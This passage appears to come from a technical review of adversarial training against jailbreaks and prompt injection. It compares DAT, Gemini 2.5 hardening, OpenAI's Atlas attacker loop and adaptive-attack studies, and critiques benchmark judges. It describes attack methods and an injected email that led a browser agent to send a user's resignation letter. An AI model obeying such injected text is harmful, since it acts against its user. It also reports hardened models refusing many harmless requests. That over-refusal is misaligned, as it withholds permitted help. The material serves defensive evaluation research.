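Adding more wordings to the training data doesn't always work, though. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), which covers models that score text instead of writing it, training on paraphrases gave weak and inconsistent protection and sometimes made ranking models easier to fool.

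### Distributional adversarial training

As a remedy, Hu and colleagues propose distributional adversarial training (DAT), which uses a diffusion language model to write the training prompts. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it can predict a reply from a prompt but can't easily work backwards. A diffusion language model starts from blanks and fills them in over several passes, in any order, so it can take a harmful reply and propose prompts that might have led to it.

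The researchers started with 100 harmful requests and a compliant reply to each. The diffusion model generated 1,000 prompts per reply, and a judge scored the target model's answers to them. The researchers kept the 16 most effective prompts for each request, or 1,600 in total. They then trained the target model on these prompts, using continuous attacks on the prompts' embeddings, much as in CAT, and a penalty for changing the model's predictions on ordinary conversations.

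The table shows the percentage of 100 new harmful requests on which each attack succeeded at least once. "Random edits" scrambles words and characters, "repeats" sends the plain request 1,000 times, and "diffusion" uses 1,024 prompts from a diffusion model. The last column shows the percentage of XSTest's harmless requests that the model answered.

| Model and defence | GCG | PAIR | Random edits | Repeats | Diffusion | Any attack | XSTest answered |
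|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, none | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| Latent training | 9 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 94 | 94 | 44.4 |
| Circuit breakers | 3 | 9 | 56 | 13 | 92 | 94 | 67.2 |
| MixAT with GCG | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
| Diffusion prompts without continuous attacks | 20 | 13 | 88 | 4 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |
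| Qwen2.5 14B, none | 92 | 45 | 98 | 27 | 99 | 100 | 74.8 |
| CAT | 9 | 14 | 11 | 0 | 92 | 93 | 54.4 |
| MixAT with GCG | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 75 | 75 | 38.8 |
| DAT | 5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 14 | 18 | 46.4 |

Circuit breakers, which alter a model's internal representations of harmful content, score well on XSTest partly because their training data included it.

DAT has by far the lowest rate for "any attack" on both models. Almost all of that lead comes from the diffusion column, where the test prompts come from the same kind of generator as DAT's training prompts. Without that column, at least one of the other four attacks worked on between 8% and 18% of requests to the DAT version of Llama and between 4% and 10% of requests to the MixAT version, depending on how much the successes overlap. On Qwen, DAT and MixAT would be about equal. The results therefore don't show that DAT protects better in general,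 though the diffusion attack is a real threat and was fair to include. None of the tests used translated or past-tense requests, even though failures on such requests motivated the method.

DAT needed both continuous attacks and diffusion prompts. Random edits worked on 88% of requests to Llama when training left out the continuous attacks, and the diffusion attack worked on the same share when training left out the diffusion prompts, as CAT does.

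DAT reduced the models' usefulness about as much as other adversarial training did. Llama's MMLU score barely changed, and Qwen's fell by 1.6 points. Qwen also dropped from 86.2% to 81.6% on an easy science exam. But both DAT models refused more than half of XSTest's harmless requests.

### An independent retest

Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, retested the released DAT models and found them considerably weaker. At least one attack worked on 44% of requests to Qwen and 47% of those to Llama, compared with 18% and 36% before. The main reason was a stronger version of PAIR, which succeeded on 35% and 38% of requests, compared with 0% and 8% before.

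PAIR is probably the closest of these attacks to a person rewording a request. In the retest, it worked on 70% of requests to the original Llama, 56% after latent training, 48% with circuit breakers and 38% after DAT. These results are better evidence for DAT than the diffusion column, because DAT's training did not use PAIR. They also show that many rewordings still get through.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues suggest that part of the problem is training on one stock refusal, which teaches the model how to begin a refusal but may not teach it to turn back after it has begun to comply. The DAT version of Qwen gave the same reply to plain harmful requests in 99.66% of 100,000 samples. When the researchers forced it to begin with the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, it no longer refused directly, but it seldom complied. It mostly broke off or repeated itself.

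In their own method, the model answers an attacked prompt while a frozen copy is given only the plain request. Training moves the model's next-token predictions towards the copy's at the same point in the reply. This reduced the "any attack" rate to 14% on Qwen and 8% on Llama. But the training used the same types of attack as the test, including PAIR and diffusion prompts. The Qwen model also answered only 31.2% of XSTest's harmless requests, and the Llama model was no better than DAT at switching to a refusal after a compliant opening.

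### What the theorem guarantees

Hu and colleagues support DAT with a theorem that compares the population risk with $R_{\text{diff}}$, the average robust loss over the prompts that the diffusion model writes:

$$|R_{\text{pop}}(\theta)-R_{\text{diff}}(\theta)|\le 2M\varepsilon$$

The robust loss must always lie between $-M$ and $M$. The number $\varepsilon$ measures how much the distribution of the generator's prompts for a harmful reply differs from the distribution of the real ones, averaged over replies. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

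If $M$ is 5 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the two risks differ by at most 2 × 5 × 0.1 = 1. A generator that never writes in certain languages would have an $\varepsilon$ of at least 0.1 if those languages made up a tenth of the real prompts. One that covered only a fifth of the real prompts would have an $\varepsilon$ of at least 0.8. The bound would then be 8 or more, which is almost useless because two risks between −5 and 5 cannot differ by more than 10.

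Nobody has measured $\varepsilon$, and doing so directly would require knowing the real distribution of prompts. There is indirect evidence that better generators help, which fits the theory. In *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM*, Lüdke, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found that diffusion models trained on more text produced more successful attacks on hardened targets. Versions fine-tuned to answer questions did poorly, apparently because they had lost the ability to infer a prompt from its reply.

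The training also departs from the theorem's assumptions. Hu and colleagues removed the cut-offs that CAT places on its loss, so there may be no finite $M$. Keeping 16 prompts out of 1,000 changes the prompts' distribution, and the theorem does not cover the further error from training on only 1,600 examples.

Filtering for effective prompts still seems to have helped. With over-refusal held equal, training on the 16 most effective prompts per request stopped the diffusion attack on 78% of requests, compared with 39% for the 16 least effective. Even training on one effective prompt per request stopped it on 46%. A random 16 would have been a useful third comparison because it would have followed the generator's distribution, as the theorem requires.

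Raising the number of prompts per request from 1 to 16 cut the diffusion attack's success rate on Llama from 54% to 22%, which is good evidence that more prompts help. (Hu and colleagues report 32% for 16 prompts in their main results and don't explain the difference.) They also present this benefit as evidence for the theorem, but the experiment doesn't test the theorem, because $\varepsilon$ depends on the generator, which was the same throughout.

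### Could a GAN do the same job?

The proof doesn't require a diffusion model. A GAN trained to write prompts for a given harmful reply would have the same guarantee with its own $\varepsilon$, and a perfect GAN would have an $\varepsilon$ of zero. The reason to use diffusion is that its $\varepsilon$ is probably much lower in practice. A diffusion language model learns by predicting hidden tokens in real text, which avoids the GAN's difficulty with gradients and much of its tendency to repeat itself. It can also learn from general text, while a GAN trained on jailbreaks has only the jailbreaks. The diffusion model used for DAT was trained on 2.3 trillion tokens, and the GANs in the Mosscap experiment were trained on 52,316 prompts.

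The diffusion model's task is also closer to an attacker's, because it generates prompts that would plausibly lead to a particular harmful reply, while a GAN is trained to match old jailbreaks. Neither generator uses the target model, so the filter has to test the prompts against it. A developer could filter a GAN's output in the same way, but the prompts that passed might not be varied enough to train on. Hu and colleagues did not compare DAT with a GAN.

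They compared the variety of diffusion prompts with that of two other attacks, GCG and random edits. The average similarity between the embeddings of two diffusion prompts was 0.178, lower than for either of the other attacks. Those attacks are easy to beat on variety because they keep most of the original request. Lüdke and colleagues found that diffusion prompts were also more varied than those from PAIR and AutoDAN, which is more impressive. Neither comparison included jailbreaks written by people.

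The evidence on transfer between models is stronger. Lüdke and colleagues generated prompts without access to the target models and tried 100 per request on GPT-5 at its minimum reasoning setting. These diffusion prompts succeeded on 53% of requests, against 13% for random edits and 4% for GCG prompts developed on Llama 3. On a Llama 3 model hardened with MixAT, diffusion prompts succeeded on 88% of requests, while no other attack exceeded 2%. But the diffusion attack used up to 2,000 tries per request, and PAIR used up to 20. If all requests were equally hard, a success rate of about 0.1% per try would be enough to reach 88% in 2,000 tries.

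Prompts that work on many models probably exploit weaknesses the models share, perhaps because the models were trained on similar text. These prompts are convenient for training because a developer can generate them once and reuse them on another model. DAT also keeps the same 1,600 prompts throughout training and updates only the changes to their embeddings. That may be a mistake, since MixAT gave much weaker protection when all its attacks were generated in advance.

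## How much protection is left when the attacker adapts?

Adversarial training usually gives some protection against an attacker who adapts to it, but much less than a static test suggests. A static test reuses attacks that predate the defence, while an adaptive attacker searches the hardened model for weaknesses the training missed. Suppose a model has 100 weak spots and training repairs 90 of them. A static test with one attack for each weak spot would show an attack success rate of 10%, but an attacker who can find any of the remaining ten will still succeed.

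Much of the recent evidence concerns prompt injection, a pressing problem for companies whose models read email and browse the web for their users.

### Gemini 2.5 against old attacks and new ones

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind hardened Gemini 2.5. In the tests, a user asks Gemini to summarise an email or a calendar invitation in which an attacker has hidden instructions. The attack succeeds if Gemini calls a function that passes on private information from the conversation, such as a passport number. This is easy to score by checking whether the function call contains that information. The attacker doesn't know what the conversation contains, so the same injected text has to work in many different conversations. The success rate is the share of simulated conversations in which the attacker's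 best text worked.

When the previous model, Gemini 2.0, had no defences, in every setting at least one of three automated attacks succeeded in over 70% of conversations, and finding a highly successful attack text cost less than $10.

The researchers built the training data for Gemini 2.5 in three steps:

1. They generated a varied set of conversations in which Gemini used tools such as email retrieval and document summaries, with different kinds of private information.
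2. They ran the three automated attacks to find injections that worked, then had a model use these as examples to write many thousands more.
3. For each successful attack, they generated a safe reply by adding a warning to the prompt that told the model not to reveal private information. They kept the replies in which the attack then failed, and used a classifier to remove any that did not simply carry out the user's request.

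They fine-tuned Gemini on the attacked conversations paired with these replies, and used reinforcement learning. In effect, the fine-tuning taught it to behave as if the warning were always there. Using model-written replies instead of handwritten ones kept the training close to Gemini's normal behaviour.

The training data included attacks that misused the email function but none that misused the calendar function, so the calendar tests show whether protection carries over to a new tool. They don't show whether it carries over to a new kind of attack, because the three attacks in the test were the same three that had supplied examples for the training data. Each attack ran afresh against Gemini 2.5:

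| Scenario | TAP, Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 | Actor-Critic, Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 | Beam Search, Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email (in the training data) | 99.8% → 53.6% | 66.2% → 40.8% | 74.8% → 4.2% |
| Calendar (held out) | 100% → 94.6% | 96.8% → 59.6% | 98.6% → 0% |

Actor-Critic, like TAP, uses an attacker model to revise injections in ordinary language. Beam Search adds random tokens to a plain instruction and keeps those that help the attack. The hardened model, like those trained with R2D2 and continuous training, resisted gibberish far better than fluent text.

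Shi and colleagues report an average reduction of about 47%. The mean of the six rates falls from 89.4% to 42.1%, which is 47 percentage points, or 53% in relative terms. A real attacker can choose the method that works best, so the best attack's success rate is a better summary than the mean. That rate fell by almost half in the email scenario but barely fell in the calendar scenario. There, TAP found a text that worked in 94.6% of conversations after 2,160 queries, half the 4,320 it had needed to find its best text against Gemini 2.0.

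The zero for Beam Search may also overstate the protection. When Shi and colleagues tested eight other defences on Gemini 2.0, attacks developed against the undefended model did better than adaptive ones in 8 of 24 comparisons. They suspect that some defences give the search poor feedback without removing the underlying weakness.

The fall can't all be attributed to adversarial training, because the base model changed as well. Gemini 2.5 was newer and more capable, and the comparison didn't include a version of it without adversarial training. The change of model might even have hidden some of the training's benefit. Shi and colleagues found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack, and they suggest that Gemini 2.5's greater capability helps explain why TAP still worked so well.

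Gemini 2.5 looked much more robust in a static test than in the adaptive ones. The static test used 1,799 prompts with injections developed against Gemini 2.0, and involved five tools that were absent from the fine-tuning data. The injections succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on Gemini 2.5. Some of this fall would probably have happened without hardening, since injections tailored to one model often stop working on another. Shi and colleagues say that without the adaptive tests they would have overestimated the new model's robustness.

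### OpenAI's loop for the Atlas browser

Google's report describes training for one generation of models, while OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a loop that keeps running after release. Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type on the user's behalf, so an injection on any page it visits could lead it to send an email or move money.

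OpenAI trained a language model by reinforcement learning to attack this agent. The attacker model can send a draft attack to a simulator, which runs the agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker model uses this record to revise the draft, and can repeat the process several times before finalizing it. OpenAI then trains an updated agent, prioritizing attacks that currently succeed. It also uses the records to improve the monitoring and safety instructions around the agent.

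In OpenAI's example, the attacker sent a user an email telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's boss. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the resignation letter.

This is close to the min-max idea, because the search for attacks continues as the agent changes. OpenAI's attacker also has an advantage over outsiders because it has access to the agent's private reasoning. It found attacks that unfolded over tens or hundreds of steps, including strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports.

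OpenAI's post of 22 December 2025 doesn't give the attacks' success rate before or after the training. Readers therefore can't tell whether the new agent, which had already gone out to all Atlas users, resists 10% or 90% of the attacks that beat its predecessor, or how well it resists attacks found by a new search. OpenAI expects that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compares it to online scams. It says it aims to make attacks harder and more expensive. That aim is sensible, and progress can be measured by how many attempts OpenAI's attacker needs per success. OpenAI could have published that number from before and after each update.

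### The Attacker Moves Second

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. They adapted their attacks to each defence and achieved success rates above 90% against most of them.

Three of the 12 were training-based:

- Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, failed on 100% of HarmBench requests.
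- StruQ, which trains a model to keep the user's instructions separate from the data it reads, failed in every case tested. The attacker's aim was modest, since it only had to make the model print a chosen phrase.
- MetaSecAlign, which protects agents that use tools, had claimed a success rate of 2% on the static attacks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks. The adaptive attack succeeded in 96% of scenarios.

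The result for Circuit Breakers shows that protection depends heavily on the attacker, since GCG had succeeded against this defense on only 3% of requests in Hu and colleagues' tests. The two evaluations used different judges and requests, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

For MetaSecAlign, the published figures also show what the training did achieve. It is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.3 70B, so the first two rows below compare a model before and after hardening. The attacker had up to 800 attempts at each scenario, and the last column covers only the scenarios in which it succeeded:

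| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Scenarios lost to a static attack | Scenarios lost to an adaptive attack | Median attempts to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.7% | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 73.2% | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 72.2% | 0% | 75% | 58 |

Hardening Llama seems to have prevented most break-ins by the static attack. Against the adaptive attack, it raised the typical number of attempts needed for a break-in from 14 to 37 and prevented break-ins in a few scenarios. The gain is real but small, since a program can make 37 attempts in minutes. The hardened model also completed more ordinary tasks than the original, so in this test the protection did not come from refusing tasks.

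Gemini 2.5 Pro belongs to the family that Google had adversarially trained, but adaptive attacks succeeded against it in every scenario, usually within a few attempts. GPT-5 Mini was the most robust of the four models, but adaptive attacks still succeeded in three quarters of the scenarios, even though the success rate of static attacks against it was zero. Nasr and colleagues expect that attackers with a larger budget would succeed in most of the rest.

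Human attackers did better than the automated search. In a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, at least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios used to test both, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the humans, because many people tried each scenario and the search ran only once. Among the people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75%.

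Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker who has plenty of computing power and knows how the defence works. Most real attackers may be less capable, but they might still succeed, because the median number of attempts was low and many of the successful injections printed in the paper are short, polite notes that look like routine office instructions.

They conclude that training on a fixed set of attacks doesn't generalise, and that the search for attacks has to take place inside the training loop. This may well be right, and MixAT's results also suggest it, but their own evidence for searching inside the loop comes from image models. They did not attack R2D2, MixAT or any of the co-trained defenders, so their study doesn't show how well those would resist such attacks. In the retest of the DAT models, at least one attack worked on 44% to 47% of requests. This suggests that such methods keep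 more protection than Circuit Breakers did, though the retest used weaker attackers.

### The newest models

OpenAI used adversarial training more heavily for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, with an updated version of the approach behind GPT-Red, its automated attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, up from 96.23%. The average failure rate per attempt therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts would have fallen from about 98% to about 19%.

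GPT-Red supplied both the tests for this figure and the training method, so a model could do well partly by learning patterns in that attacker's prompts. OpenAI's jailbreak tests are better designed in this respect. Half of the prompts in the static tests came from an attacker that had supplied no training data. A second set of tests used attackers that adapted to the model's answers over several messages. OpenAI describes these attackers as quite different from those used in training, and counts the model as successful only if it resists every attempt the attacker is allowed. Astra did better than earlier models on both kinds of test. This is some of the best evidence so far that adversarial training can protect against unfamiliar attackers, although it comes from the company selling the model.

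OpenAI also explains that earlier models look worse on the static jailbreaks partly because attackers designed those prompts to beat them. The same bias affected Google's comparison of Gemini 2.0 and 2.5.

For prompt injection, the security firm Gray Swan runs a benchmark that covers several companies' models. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results that Anthropic published for it in July:

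| Model | Probability that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

The tenfold gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is too large to dismiss, but the table can't show what caused it, because the finished products differ in much more than adversarial training. The number of attempts also doesn't show whether the attacks were adaptive. Fifteen tries are an adaptive test if the attacker studies each reply, but only a stricter static test if they come from an existing stock of injections. These results predate Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4, so they don't show how those models compare.

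Anthropic says that Opus 5 improved more on prompt injection than on any of its other agent safety tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on the model's browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a fair sample of real attacks, 129 failures would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. The headline's "may have solved" is therefore premature, particularly for an agent that might visit thousands of pages a day.

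Results also vary with how the attack reaches the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates when attackers typed injections directly into the chat, but higher rates when they arrived through tools and outside content. The contrast was even bigger for an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attempts worked in a restricted coding environment, while a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its screen.

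### Is it the model or the filter?

In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI lists three layers of protection against cyber abuse: refusals that the model learned in training, classifiers that check its activity, and later detection of people who misuse it. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI strengthened the second layer by adding classifiers that read the model's internal activations. Someone testing the whole product, rather than the model alone, could easily mistake that improvement for better training. OpenAI avoided this in Astra's jailbreak tests by switching off the production safeguards.

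Google's results make it possible to separate the effects in one case. One of the simplest defences that Shi and colleagues tried was the warning they had used to generate safe replies, which they placed after the untrusted content. These are TAP's success rates in the held-out calendar scenario:

| Model | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 100% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5, adversarially trained | 94.6% | 6.2% |

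The warning gave far more protection than the training here. Adding the training to the warning helped a little, though the 4.6-point difference could be partly due to luck in the searches. The warning tells the model never to reveal private information, which is a problem when users want an assistant to send their details to someone. The training might avoid this problem.

Anthropic also reports results for Opus 4.6 with and without additional safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its screen, attackers with 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without the safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them.

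Filters can also make a system less useful. Nasr and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with PIGuard, a classifier that looks for injections in the material the model reads. PIGuard reduced the adaptive attack's success rate from 100% to 71%, but the share of ordinary tasks the system completed fell from 74% to 39%. PromptGuard, the classifier in the Mosscap experiment, hardly affected ordinary tasks, but the attack still succeeded in 94% of scenarios.

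Developers can multiply the layers' failure rates to work out the combined protection only if the layers fail independently. In that case, a model and a filter that each stop 90% of attacks would together stop 99%. But an adaptive attacker will search for prompts that get past both, so developers need to test the whole system as well as the model alone.

### What a credible measurement needs

The evaluation should use an attacker who knows how the defence works and attacks the hardened model directly. It should also include attacks developed against the original model, since these sometimes work better, and judge the defence by whichever attack does the most damage. Skilled human attackers are also worth including because they outperformed the automated search.

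A reported success rate should also state how many attempts the attacker had, and preferably there should be rates for several numbers of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in Gray Swan's testing, very strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. A developer can't reliably calculate the later figures from the first. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the rate would have reached 99% after a hundred attempts. The actual rate was lower, probably because some scenarios were much harder to break than others.

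The tests should include kinds of attacks that the training never used. Google held out a tool but not an attack method, while OpenAI held out whole attackers in its jailbreak tests. Holding out attackers is a harder test, and it is most informative when the developer reports results for familiar and unfamiliar attacks separately. A combined success rate of 5% could mean 5% for both, or 0% for familiar attacks and 10% for unfamiliar ones.

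The test also needs harmless controls that resemble the attacks. Shi and colleagues argue that adversarial training need not make a model worse, and cite Gemini 2.5's score of 1392 on LMArena, a public ranking in which people compare chatbots' answers. The score shows that the model was competitive, but not whether adversarial training made it worse, because there was no version without that training to compare. It also provides little evidence about mistakes the training might cause, such as ignoring instructions that the user wants followed. A better control would be a user's request that the assistant follow the directions in a colleague's email.

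Finally, the judge has to be accurate. This matters more for jailbreaks than for the Gemini tests, where a program could check for a passport number. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) sent the same 250 prompts to each of seven open models and scored the replies in two ways. A simple rule counted a reply as a successful attack unless it was very short or contained a standard refusal phrase. A language model, Phi-4, also read the replies and graded how harmful they were. The figures are shares of attack prompts:

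| Model | Rule-based judge | Phi-4 as judge, some or full harm | Phi-4 as judge, full harm only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.8% | 18.4% | 0.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 39.6% | 62.0% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.6% | 30.8% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.4% | 29.2% | 1.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 18.4% | 26.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.8% | 17.2% | 1.6% |
| Phi-4 14B | 11.2% | 20.0% | 2.8% |

Llama 3.1 is the most vulnerable model according to the rule. According to Phi-4, it is the second safest when any harm counts and the safest when only full harm counts. Much of the disagreement arises because the rule's list of refusal phrases used straight apostrophes, while Llama 3.1 often wrote curly ones, so the rule missed at least 49 of its refusals. Correcting just those would lower Llama 3.1's rate under the rule from 40.8% to about 21%.

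Phi-4's judgments may be wrong too. Niloy and Rahaman had not yet checked either judge against human labels, and in a preliminary check, a non-expert found much less harm than Phi-4 did. Phi-4 was also given only the first 500 characters of each reply, and it was one of the seven models it graded.

*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with human labels on 330 replies to jailbreaks, leaving out obvious refusals. Only replies that fully answered the harmful question were labelled successes. Eight existing judging methods agreed with these labels between 29% and 81% of the time. One method scored 78% without recognising any successful attacks, apparently because it labelled every reply a failure and 78% of them were. The published precision and recall imply that the eight methods would have reported success rates between 0% and about 92% for the same replies, compared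 with 22% from the human labels. The paper's own method agreed with the labels 97% of the time, but the same team had chosen the definition of success, and a developer worried about partial answers might want a looser one.

Judge errors don't necessarily cancel out when a developer compares a model before and after training. A rule that looks for refusal phrases can overstate the safety of a hardened model, as it may have done in the AdvPrompter tests, but it will understate the safety of one that learned to refuse in words the rule doesn't look for. The developer should therefore have people label a sample of replies from both versions, and check that the judge makes similar errors on each. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand, after finding that an automated attacker could score highly by exploiting the scoring method without defeating the defence.
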